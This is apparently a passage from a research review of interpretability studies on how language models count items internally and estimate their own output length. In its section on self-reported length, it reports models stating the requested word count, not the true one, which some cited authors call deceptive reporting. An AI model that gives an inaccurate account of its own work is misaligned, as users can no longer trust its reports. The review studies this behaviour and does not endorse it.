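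### Changing the number that a probe reads

A probe that reads the count correctly 96% of the time may seem to have found the number that the model uses for its answer. Dai and Fan tested this by changing the number and leaving everything else in the vector alone. If ŷ is the original reading and w holds the probe's weights, an edit that sets the reading to a chosen count c is

h̃ = h + (c − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

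They made such edits at the last token of the prompt, at all four depths, and the stated count hardly ever changed. Only gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave a different answer, and that answer didn't follow the count they had set.

At an early layer, this result is not conclusive, because later layers could read the items again and restore the original count. But the edit also had no effect at the last layer, where no later layer could restore the count. When the researchers replaced the whole vector at the last layer with one from another list, the first token of the answer matched the other list in all 20 trials per model. It still matched when they set the probe's reading back to its original value, but never when they transferred only the part of the vector that the probe reads.

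The answer comes from another part of the vector, which aligns with the directions the output layer uses for number tokens. This part forms late in the network, both when the model counts and when it copies a number from the prompt or looks one up in a list.

This seriously complicates comparisons between decoded and stated counts. Suppose a probe reads 41 at the last token and the model states 40. The model may have produced its answer without using the probed direction at that position, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that it was about to state 41 and overrode it.

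### Moving the count itself

Edits at the items had a different result. Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item position from a chosen layer onward, by up to 8 in either direction. They edited along several directions that together contained most of the variation between counts, while the earlier edit used only the probe's direction. In gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift, so a shift of 8 changed the stated count by about 2 to 4. Random shifts of the same size mostly had much less effect.

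The shift worked only when it began in the middle of the network. After an early shift, the later layers seem to have recomputed the count from the tokens, and by the time a late shift began, the answer had already formed. The shift had no effect on the other three models at any of the layers tested. Their count may pass through layers between those tested, or through directions that the edit missed.

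The researchers also replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items in a list with those from another list, then let the original list continue. They replaced activations from layer 8 upward in two of the models and from layer 5 upward in the third. Suppose the original list has 20 items, the other has 30, and 5 more items follow. The text now contains 25 items, but a tally that continues from the replaced activations would reach 35.

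| Model | Answers that exactly continued the other list's count |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 18 |

Replacing the activations with those from a list of the same length changed nothing, so the disruption itself doesn't cause the effect. A model that only added up the items at the end would not have given these answers, because the text still had the same number of items. The results extend the evidence for a tally from nine items to lists of several dozen, though in two of the models fewer than half the answers were exact.

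The same method worked, less reliably, on a task without counting. Gemma read a series of swaps between objects and had to say where each object ended up. Replacing the activations at the last swap with those from another series moved the reported locations towards that series' locations in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham edit. When the model could reason first, it went back over the text and undid the edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases. The internal state thus matters most when the model answers immediately, since reasoning can replace it if the text lets the model work out the answer again.

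### Where the usable count is, and how large it can be

In the models where interventions worked, the count that affects the answer is represented in the middle layers, at the items and probably at the separators between them. A probe can read a count most easily at the last token, but the count it reads there has little or no influence on the answer.

The evidence covers fairly small numbers. Hasani and colleagues used lists of up to 9 items. Dai and Fan shifted the count in lists of up to 90% of each model's capacity, which is about 32 items for gpt-oss-20b and 67 for Gemma. Past the capacity, the same shift moved the answer by at most 0.1 for each unit of shift. Fewer than 20 of the 205 models could count 212 identical items. Those models all came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and none was among the six whose activations the researchers examined.

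Counting 212 words may be harder still. Words vary in length, so tokens that begin a word are mixed with tokens that continue one, much like the target items in the mixed lists. If paragraph breaks reset the tally, as a run of oranges does, the model would also have to add up several smaller counts. The open models tested so far are therefore unlikely to keep an exact internal count of 212, but they could keep a rough one, which would be enough to tell 212 from 300.

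## How a correct internal count fails to reach the answer

Dai and Fan found that the count a probe reads can have little influence on the model's answer. In several studies from 2026, a probe recovered the true count from a model that was about to give a wrong one.

The studies used simple counting tasks. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Sohan Venkatesh) tested five small models on how often a word appeared in a list such as "apple apple apple". Datta and colleagues had models count letters in a single word. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) used short passages that mention animals, and *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) used lists of different words in brackets. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested video models on counting the repetitions of an exercise.

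| Study | What the model counts | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Copies of a word, 3 to 15 | Off by 0.09 to 0.25 on average (Llama-3.2-1B) | "8" for 10 copies |
| Datta and colleagues | A letter in a word, mostly 1 to 3 | Over 80% right in most layers | About 33% right, which is chance |
| Garcia | Animals in a passage, 1 to 9 | 98.7% right (Qwen3-8B) | 13.7% right |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Words in a list, 3 to 15 | 92% to 98% right (seven models) | 30% to 89% right |
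| Khoshnoodi and Bargal | Repetitions in a real video, 1 to 20 | Within one 45% to 50% of the time (two models) | Within one 24% to 38% of the time |

Studies differ on why a model can answer incorrectly when a probe finds the correct count inside it. A late layer may replace the right number with a wrong one, the output layer may be unable to read the count in the form the model stores it, or the model may be biased toward certain numbers. The probe may also be doing some of the counting itself, in which case the gap between the model's internal count and its answer is smaller than it appears.

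### How good the probes are when the model is wrong

A probe that is usually right will often be right when the model is wrong, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. On 520 lists of common words, the probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-32B was right 92.3% of the time, and the model was wrong 29.6% of the time. If the errors were unrelated, the probe would be right and the model wrong on

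0.923 × 0.296 = 27%

of the lists. The actual figure was 25%, so the number of disagreements alone is not evidence of anything unusual.

The probe's accuracy on the wrong answers is more informative. Across the seven models it was 85% to 96%. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true count among the errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. The contrast is easiest to see in Qwen2.5-32B on longer lists:

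| Items in the list | Probe right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 100% |
| 11 | 85% | 5% |
| 12 | 75% | 75% |
| 13 | 85% | 25% |
| 14 | 88% | 85% |
| 15 | 93% | 0% |

The model does much worse on odd numbers, but the probe doesn't.

The researchers trained a second probe to predict the number the model would give. When the model's answer was wrong, this probe predicted it correctly only 40% to 76% of the time, so even at the last layer the true count was easier to read than the model's own answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) describes a related pattern in models that take images as well as text. Probes for the true count stopped improving in the earlier layers, while probes for the model's answer were most accurate near the last layer, which suggests that the answer forms later than the count.

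These probes work only within the range of their training data, so one trained on short lists would be useless for a text of 212 words. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of up to 10 items, it predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15. When they instead left a single length between 11 and 14 out of the training data, the probe predicted that length correctly more than 70% of the time.

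### Could the probe be doing the counting?

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for sums. Probes predicted the correct result even when the model got it wrong, but they might have learned to compute it from the numbers in the question. Even a linear probe can do this. Suppose the activations h hold the two numbers a and b along separate directions, so that u · h = a and v · h = b. A probe with the weights u + v then gives

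(u + v) · h = a + b

The probe outputs the sum although the model never added the numbers.

The same could happen with a list. If the activations at the last token held separate counts for the two halves of a list, 6 and 5, the probe's weighted sum could give 11 even though nothing in the model represented 11. The probe's output could also reflect anything else that grows with the list, such as token position, which is a confound for the section on comparing internal and stated counts. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out either possibility, because it shows only that the probe can't fit counts unrelated to the activations.

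Datta and colleagues used no word in both the training and the test data, so the probe couldn't rely on memorising the letters in each word. It could still add up letter counts that the model holds separately for different parts of a word.

However, a linear probe can't do much more than add. Garcia trained similar probes on school mathematics problems with one-digit answers, and they explained almost none of the variation in the answers (R² near zero). The probes therefore don't solve problems that take several steps. If the models in the counting studies lack an explicit total, a single weighted sum of their activations would probably produce it. A later section discusses whether that would mean the model *knows* the count.

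### Late layers that change the number

Venkatesh gave each model the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked it to reply with only the count. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, though Qwen2.5-3B also answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana".

Venkatesh used only 13 prompts per model for the probes, one for each length from 3 to 15. He trained each probe on twelve prompts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each prompt had been held out once. For Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. He then applied the logit lens at three points in each layer, before attention, after attention and after the MLP, to see which part changed the top-ranked number. In each of the three models that failed, an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the network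 changed it to the final wrong answer. He concluded that this MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count.

His own readings for Llama-3.2-1B complicate that conclusion. The true count here is 10:

| Layer | Top number entering | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

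The MLP in layer 14 replaces one wrong number, "12", with another, "8". From layer 14 onward, the right answer, "10", is among the top five but never ranks first.

"12" ranks first on entry to layer 14 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so it isn't a slightly inaccurate count either. The MLP changes it to "8" each time, which corrects the number for 8-word lists but makes it wrong for 12-word lists.

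Removing the MLP doesn't restore the correct answer. When Venkatesh set its output to zero, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 and 10 words. It answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words, and 7 for a list of 8 words that it had previously counted correctly.

This barely affects the probe's reading, which has an R² of 0.997 at layer 14. The MLP therefore leaves the readable count in place and changes only the number that the output layer would give. For Llama-3.2-1B, the lens finds no point at which the output layer would have given the correct answer, so it is misleading to say that the MLP overwrites one.

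Llama-3.2-3B fits the description better. For ten words, "10" ranks first on entry to layer 26, and the MLP there changes it to "14". The number on entry follows the length of the list roughly. It is 6 for seven words, 8 for nine, and 10 for ten, eleven and twelve. Venkatesh tried two ways of disabling the MLP:

| Words in the list | Intact | Output set to zero | Output replaced with an average |
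|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

The average works better, but it comes from lists of ten different words, for which this model answers 11. Using it may therefore have pushed the answers towards 11 as well as removing the push towards 14.

Small changes to the prompt also helped this model. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words, it answered 10, and the MLP in layer 26 made "14" less likely. New separators did not help Llama-3.2-1B, but it counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit "1" or "0" instead of a word. Venkatesh ran the internal analyses on one prompt per condition, so it is unclear how well the results generalise.

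Datta and colleagues also found late changes when models counted letters. For each component, they measured how much it widened the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct one:

Δp = P(model's answer) − P(correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP produced nearly the whole effect, 7.5 points. The researchers call this suppression of the correct answer, but the gap would also widen if the wrong answer's probability rose while the correct answer's stayed the same.

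The researchers also measured the gap only on questions the model got wrong, where the late layers are bound to favour the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to nearly every question, so the same layers presumably favour "1" when it is correct. To distinguish a general bias towards "1" from suppression of the right answer, the researchers would have to measure the same components on questions the model got right.

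Part of the letter count is lost before these layers act. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes were more than 90% accurate on single tokens in the early layers and more than 80% accurate at the last token of the word, but always below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Many attention heads each seem to carry a little of the count from the word to the answer, and Datta and colleagues found no head that specialises in this.

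The best evidence that a correct number is replaced by a wrong one comes from Ait Hou and colleagues. They took lists of 11, 13 or 15 items that the model had miscounted, supplied the leading "1" of the answer, and used the logit lens to track the second digit across layers. In two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 27B, the correct digit was more probable than the wrong one in the middle layers but less probable in the late layers. By the end of the network, the wrong digit had an average probability of 0.77 to 0.92.

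Late replacement isn't the main problem in every model. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that the share of prompts on which the correct number ranked first among the number tokens peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and was 38.6% at the last layer, nine layers later. The late layers could account for only a small drop in accuracy, because on most prompts the lens didn't rank the correct number first at any depth.

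### A count in a direction the output layer barely reads

Garcia proposes that Qwen3-8B holds the count in a direction that its output layer nearly ignores. The output layer scores each token k by taking the dot product of that token's row of weights, e_k, with the final vector h:

score_k = e_k · h

If the count changes h along a direction w, the score changes only to the extent that w and e_k point the same way. Garcia measured this with the cosine, ignoring its sign. At every layer, the average cosine between the probe's direction and the number tokens' rows was at most 0.032, so they are nearly at right angles. These are some of the comparisons he made:

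| Direction | Cosine with the relevant output rows |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.013 |
| Count probe, average over layers | 0.016 |
| Difference between average activations for different counts | 0.038 |
| Probe for the token the model is about to produce | 0.115 |
| Probe for the answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The probe's direction is no better aligned with the number tokens than a random direction is. Directions for things the model does output are clearly better aligned, so having 4,096 dimensions doesn't by itself explain the low cosine.

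Even with a small cosine, the effect can be large if the activations move far enough along the direction. The rows for the digits have an average length of 1.455, so at a cosine of 0.032, moving 10 units changes a digit's score by about 0.5, and moving 100 units changes it by about 4.7.

The count may also occupy more than one direction. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, a single-direction probe became unreliable in the later layers, but a linear probe with a separate direction for each count kept working. A cosine for a single direction could therefore miss the part of the count that the output layer uses.

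The most serious problem for Garcia's explanation comes from his own tests on everyday prompts, such as "In the park, I saw ... How many dogs did I see?" In a chat format, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of these correctly, even though the cosine was just as low (0.015) and the probe's R² just as high (0.996). Poor alignment therefore can't by itself explain why the same model fails elsewhere.

Garcia measured the 13.7% accuracy on the main task by comparing only the scores of the nine digit tokens, so chance is 11.1%. Across the whole vocabulary, a non-digit token ranked first on all 600 test prompts. The model was about to write something else, such as the start of an explanation, when the experiment forced it to produce a digit. When the model wrote freely, it was right 7.2% of the time in the main comparison and between 0.1% and 38.8% in others, depending on the prompt format and the token limit.

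### Repairs that need training

Garcia tested his explanation by repairing the model. He first retrained only the output layer's rows for the digits 1 to 9, which hold 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. Accuracy among the digit tokens rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. He also fine-tuned the attention layers' query and value weights with LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weights.

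| Version of Qwen3-8B | Best digit | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attention fine-tuned | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The retrained rows failed completely when the model wrote freely. In a separate test, the model produced no digit in its first eight tokens. The 83.1% for fine-tuned attention is an average over five training runs that mixed counting animals, counting characters and addition. Three runs trained only on counting animals reached 94.5% to 97%.

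The success of the nine rows shows that the unchanged model already had the count in a usable form only if "usable" means that a trained readout can find it. Each new row computes a weighted sum of the final activations, using weights that Garcia trained on the correct answers, so together the rows amount to another linear probe. Their success isn't separate evidence that the original output layer, or any other part of the model, could use the count.

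The repair depends on the activations already containing the answer. On the mathematics problems where probes found almost nothing, training nine new rows raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 12.8%.

Fine-tuning attention is harder to interpret because it changes how all 36 layers gather information from the text. The fine-tuned model may use a count that the original model already had, or it may have learned a better way to count. Garcia argues that it uses the existing count. After fine-tuning, the correct digit's median rank in the final vocabulary scores improved from about 56,000th to 1st, while the alignment of the early count direction hardly changed.

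But in a comparison of single training runs, fine-tuning the feed-forward layers gave 96.0% accuracy in free writing, while fine-tuning the queries and values gave 63.5%. The correct digit still ranked 3,384th by the same measure. Training can therefore fix the answers without fixing the alignment, so a successful repair doesn't identify the original fault.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence about the original model because it leaves the weights unchanged. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B to list the items before giving the number, the models answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly. These models can turn a count into a correct answer, at least when their own text helps them keep track. But listing the items gives them a new way to count, so the result doesn't show that they were using the count the probe had read.

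### The same comparison in video models

Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained probes on the final vector, the same one the output layer reads. No later layer can change this vector, and like the probes, the output layer is linear, apart from a rescaling step. They argue that any count a probe finds is therefore available to the output layer. This means that some set of output weights could read the count, but the weights the model learned in training may not.

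They tested Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on real exercise videos and on simple animations, in which a disc flashes or a pendulum swings between 1 and 20 times. They trained each probe on 1,000 clips. The table gives the average error in repetitions:

| Clips | Model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Real | Qwen3-VL | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Animated | Cosmos-Reason2 | 7.75 | 0.62 |
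| Animated | Qwen3-VL | 7.77 | 0.59 |

Part of this advantage comes from the probe's training, which limits it to the numbers from 1 to 20, a range the models had no way of learning. The test clips cover those counts evenly, so always answering 10 would give an average error of 5.0, which is lower than three of the four answer errors.

The animation results, which look like the strongest evidence, probably don't reflect a count of flashes. Every clip lasts 4 seconds, which rules out length as a clue but makes the count proportional to the flashing speed. The models also see only about 16 frames of each clip, so a clip with 14 to 20 flashes has roughly one frame per flash, too few to show each flash starting and ending. The probes still came within one of the true count more than 90% of the time, probably by using the pattern of frames that each speed produces.

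The real videos are a fairer test, especially for Cosmos-Reason2, which saw a median of 57 frames per clip. Its probe did better than its answers even after controlling for clip length. The correlation with the true count was 0.71 for the probe and 0.33 for the answers. The probe's advantage was largest for 14 to 20 repetitions, where the average error was 2.75 for the probe and 6.35 for the answers. For 7 to 13 repetitions, there was almost no difference.

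The video results therefore support a weaker version of the finding from text. The final vector contains more information about the count than the answer does, but on real clips the probe gave the exact number only about a quarter of the time.

### Number habits

If models failed to count for the same general reason, such as long lists or awkward tokens, they should make similar mistakes. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists and found that their mistakes differed:

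- Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-32B, and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number for an odd one. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, tended to answer 12 for 11 items and 14 for 15. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-72B.
- OLMo 2 32B concentrated its errors on a few numbers in the middle of the range.
- Llama 3.1 70B gave too low a number in 99% of its errors on common words.

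Each model's mistakes were distinctive enough that a simple classifier, given a set of 40 wrong answers, could tell which of the seven models had produced them 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Models from the same developer don't always share a habit. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, tended to give the same number for longer lists and showed no preference for even numbers.

Difficult tokens don't explain the errors. All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings used about four times as many tokens per item. The strings may have been easier to keep apart because they are more distinctive.

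Models in the other studies show similar habits. Qwen2.5-3B always answers "1" for letters, and Llama-3.2-1B favors "8" for repeated words. On the videos that Khoshnoodi and Bargal used, 10 made up 13.7% of the models' answers, and the models tended to give a number more often if it is common in ordinary text (a correlation of 0.41).

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, seems to strengthen these preferences. Qwen2.5-32B was 47 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones before instruction tuning, and 77 points more accurate afterwards. Ait Hou and colleagues searched part of OLMo's training data for a surplus of the number the model favours, but found nothing that explained the preference.

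They also tested whether models with the same habit have the same fault. In Qwen2.5-32B, they had traced much of the late push towards the wrong digit to the MLPs. They therefore multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its effect at half strength. To avoid picking a layer that worked by luck, they chose the layer using half of the failures and tested it on the other half.

| Model | Odd-length errors corrected |
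|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.5% |

The same kind of error can therefore have different internal causes. An earlier test had suggested a success rate of about 69% for Gemma, but this figure was misleading because the test used only eight failures and researchers chose the best layer from the same sample.

Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the intervention corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, so it isn't really a repair. If a late component had simply been blocking a correct count, disabling it should have fixed wrong answers without changing so many correct ones. Shifting the activations from the average for the wrong count towards the average for the right one corrected 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but in Gemma it also reduced accuracy on a sample of previously correct answers from 100% to 35%.

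### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In all three explanations, the failure occurs between the count that a probe can read and the number that the output layer scores highest. This fits Dai and Fan's finding that the answer comes from a different part of the final vector than the one their probe read.

The explanations are also partly compatible. Suppose a list has 11 items, and each number's score is the sum of a contribution from the internal count and one from habit (the figures are invented):

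| Number | From the count | From habit | Total | Total if the count counted five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

The count favours 11 only slightly, so a small preference for 12 decides the answer. Poor alignment would weaken the count's contribution, and a late MLP could add the preference for 12. If the count contributed more strongly, the model would answer correctly despite that preference. Ait Hou and colleagues point out that the output rows for neighbouring digits are very similar, so a small late change is enough to turn one digit into the next.

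The two explanations differ on whether the correct number ever ranks first. If a late layer overwrites it, the logit lens should show it ranking first in earlier layers, as it does for the second digit in Qwen2.5-32B. If the output layer can't read the count, the correct number should rarely rank first at any layer, which is closer to what Garcia found in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.2-1B doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because its logit lens readings hardly change with list length. No single fault seems to explain the errors in all these models.

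In the 300/212 example, where the model writes 212 words but claims the requested 300, the requested length would also compete with the count. If the activations held a rough count near 212 just before the closing claim, the logit lens could find it if later layers overwrote it, but only a trained probe could find it if it was poorly aligned with the output vocabulary. If the model tends to repeat the requested length, it would claim 300 words as readily for a 150-word text as for a 212-word one.

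## What models say about the length of their own text

In the counting studies so far, researchers mostly gave models material to count, such as a list of apples. A model that ends an essay with "300 words" is making a claim about its own text, and the instruction still contains a number that it could repeat. The stated count can therefore come from an internal estimate of the text's length or from the request. The two sources lead to different predictions when the text misses its target:

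| Requested length | True count | Stated count if the model repeats the request | Stated count from an accurate estimate | Stated count halfway between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | about 300 | about 300 |
| 300 | 212 | 300 | about 212 | about 256 |
| 300 | 150 | 300 | about 150 | about 225 |
| 200 | 212 | 200 | about 212 | about 206 |

A text that meets its target reveals nothing about the source, and a text that narrowly misses it reveals little.

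A model can also state the requested length without copying it from the request, even when its internal estimate is inaccurate. Suppose a model is asked for 300 words and stops when its estimate reaches 300, but the estimate rises by 1.4 for every word. The model would stop after about 214 words and report 300 based on its estimate. If the text were half as long and the request unchanged, it would report about 150, whereas a model that repeats the request would still report 300.

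### Stated counts lean towards the request

In the largest test of such claims, Zhang and colleagues told all 26 models in their LIFEBench study to end each response with "the actual number of words generated, rather than the instructed target". The requested lengths ran from 128 to 8,192 words, doubling at each step, and a program counted the words in each response.

Most models wrote too much when asked for a short text and too little when asked for a long one. The counts they stated for their own text erred in the same direction, but were closer to the requested length than the true counts were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models anchor their estimates on the requested length.

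This pattern shows that stated counts are pulled towards the requested length, but not how strongly. In the example with 300 words requested and 212 written, any stated count from 213 to 387 is closer to 300 than the true count is, so a claim of 220 words would fit the pattern as well as a claim of 299.

Zhang and colleagues summarised each model with two curves, one for its true counts and one for its stated counts. Both have the form

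y = e^b · x^a

where x is the requested length and y the count. A model that always repeats the request has a stated curve with a = 1 and b = 0. If a is 0.7 for the true counts, doubling the request makes the text only about 1.6 times as long. A stated curve that runs between the request and the true counts is harder to interpret. It could come from a model that always states an intermediate number, or from one that copies the request in some replies and estimates in others.

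Zhang and colleagues found that models' stated word counts were too low for short texts and too high for long ones. Ordinary uncertainty about length doesn't explain this well, because a model unsure of its estimate might lean towards a typical length, such as 500 words, which would produce the opposite errors.

GLM-4-9B-Chat came closest to just repeating the requested length, since its stated counts matched the instructions even when its texts didn't. In the benchmark's main test, it missed targets of 4,096 words by 75% on average. If its texts were about as short in this experiment, its stated counts were roughly four times the actual counts.

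Both o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently understated how many words they had written. A bias towards the requested length could explain this when a text is longer than requested, as both models' texts often were at medium lengths in the main test. It can't explain an understated count when a text is shorter than requested, and o1-mini's English texts fell 51% short of 4,096-word targets.

The most accurate stated counts came from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with and without reasoning. These models also follow length instructions better, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that awareness of length helps models follow them. But a model that usually complies can state an accurate count by repeating the requested length. In the main test, o3-mini missed targets of 128 to 1,024 words by 5% to 8%, so a count copied from the target would have been off by about the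 same amount.

Zhang and colleagues also write that some models have no idea how many words they generated and are "just 'deceiving' themselves". Elsewhere they suggest that a false report could be "a form of deceptive reporting". These explanations differ, because a model that deceives its user must have some information that its claim is false. Comparing only the stated, requested and true counts can't distinguish between them.

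### Asking about a text without the request

Researchers can keep a model from copying the requested length by removing it from the prompt. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B summarize government reports, with target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each model its own summaries in a new prompt and asked how many tokens each summary contained.

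In all three models, the average error grew with the length of the text, including when the researchers asked for the length in words or sentences. Some growth is expected, because a constant 20% error would be 20 tokens in a 100-token text and 80 tokens in a 400-token text. None of these errors can come from a model repeating a requested length.

Xiao and colleagues also found that models estimated length better where they controlled it better. Across texts of different lengths, this is weak evidence that the two abilities are linked, because errors in estimation and control both tend to grow with length. A comparison within Llama is more informative. Llama estimated length much better in words than in tokens, and it also followed word targets better than token targets.

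To test whether a missing count causes the failures, they interrupted the models at the ends of sentences and inserted the true count so far. The table gives the average distance between the length of a summary and its target:

| Model | Tokens, no feedback | Tokens, with feedback | Words, no feedback | Words, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 | 61 | 71 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 23 | 61 | 21 |
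| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 | 34 | 33 | 16 |

Feedback reduced the error by half or more in five of the six comparisons, so these models match a target length much better when they don't have to keep count themselves. The remaining errors must have other causes, because the models could read the correct count in their own text.

*TASE* (2025) reports a similar decline with length when models count the tokens in a sentence. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did well on short sentences but became steadily less accurate on longer ones. Only OpenAI's o3 remained accurate up to about 250 words or tokens, which would cover the 212-word text in the example.

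Models can also overestimate or underestimate the length of their text when they had no target length. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. After each solution, the researchers asked the model how many tokens it had used and divided its estimate by the true number.

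When the model's reasoning included concerns about running out of space, its length estimates were about 24% too high on average. Otherwise they were 19% too low. For a 280-token reply, these errors would give estimates of about 347 and 227 tokens.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up too early because they overestimate the work. The wording of their question allows another explanation. A model that abandons a puzzle halfway may report the number of tokens a full solution would have taken, which would make its estimate too high even if it had accurately tracked how much it had written.

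Models' general descriptions of themselves are even less informative about length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of their own verbosity barely correlated with the number of words they wrote (0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.47). But when language models judged the verbosity of responses, their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87. Both results concern verbosity ratings rather than word-count estimates, but the contrast suggests that models respond to the length of a text they are given far more reliably than they describe their own verbosity.

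### Newer models and familiar numbers

The models in the LIFEBench experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a related task. They gave each model 50 prompts of different lengths and asked it to estimate the number of tokens in its current context, which was text the model had received rather than written.

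GPT-5.4 came closest to the true counts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate them. On longer prompts, the models' answers clustered on values such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. Shao and colleagues suspect that these numbers reflect patterns from training. If so, a stated count can also come from a learned tendency to produce certain numbers, as in the list-counting studies, and a precise-looking figure is not evidence that the model measured the text.

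The estimates improved when the researchers inserted the true count so far into the prompt, and improved more when they inserted it closer to the question. A number in the context therefore strongly influences the answer. A correct partial count helps, but a requested length could mislead the model.

GPT-5.4 was the better estimator of the two models, but in the *StoryScope* statistics it missed its length targets by more than twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The link that Xiao and colleagues found in small models between good estimation and good length control may not hold between model families, though the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

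Some recent models do very well on tests of word counting. On NC-Bench's *Word Counting* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 99.56%, GPT-5 96.13%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning 94.65%. These scores don't show that a model counts the words in an essay before stating its length at the end.

### Counts that a model writes out

A model can also work out a count in writing. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes Claude's system prompt from May 2025, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. The prompt instructs Claude to number each word, letter or character before answering when a user asks for a count. Claude can then give the last number in the list as its answer, without needing an internal total.

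*Plan-and-Write* (2025) uses the same idea to control length. The model numbers its words as it drafts a text, which makes its progress toward the requested length visible, and then tidies up the result.

Reasoning models sometimes count their words in writing without being asked. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a response in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was off. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones. Some of the accurate counts that models stated in the main experiment may therefore come from written counting rather than an internal estimate, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also among the more accurate models without reasoning.

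Another of their experiments tests the internal count more directly by telling models to insert a marker after every 100 words in texts of 512 to 8,192 words. The model has to put each marker in the right place, so copying the number 100 from the instruction doesn't help. At short and moderate lengths, most models' average intervals were close to 100 words. At longer lengths, some models became erratic, and Qwen2.5-7B's intervals ranged from 50 to 800 words. Both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning stayed precise at all lengths.

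Many models can thus count words fairly accurately across a span of about 100 words, at least when instructed to. A 212-word text would contain two markers, which a model could use to estimate a total of slightly over 200. The ordinary essay in the example has no such markers.

### Training a model to count its own output

Several of the researchers behind LIFEBench went on to ask whether a model that learns to count its finished texts also becomes better at writing to length. Their method, *LARFT*, combines two kinds of training. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a request and training makes the better ones more likely. If c is the requested length and L the true count, the reward is

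R = max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c)

A 212-word response to a request for 300 words earns 1 − 88/300 = 0.71.

The second kind of training reuses the same responses. The researchers show the model its finished text, without the original request, and ask how many words it contains. The correct answer for the 212-word text is 212, so even a failed response can teach the model to count. The prompt doesn't include the requested length, so the model can't answer by repeating it.

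Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

loss = length loss + λ × counting loss

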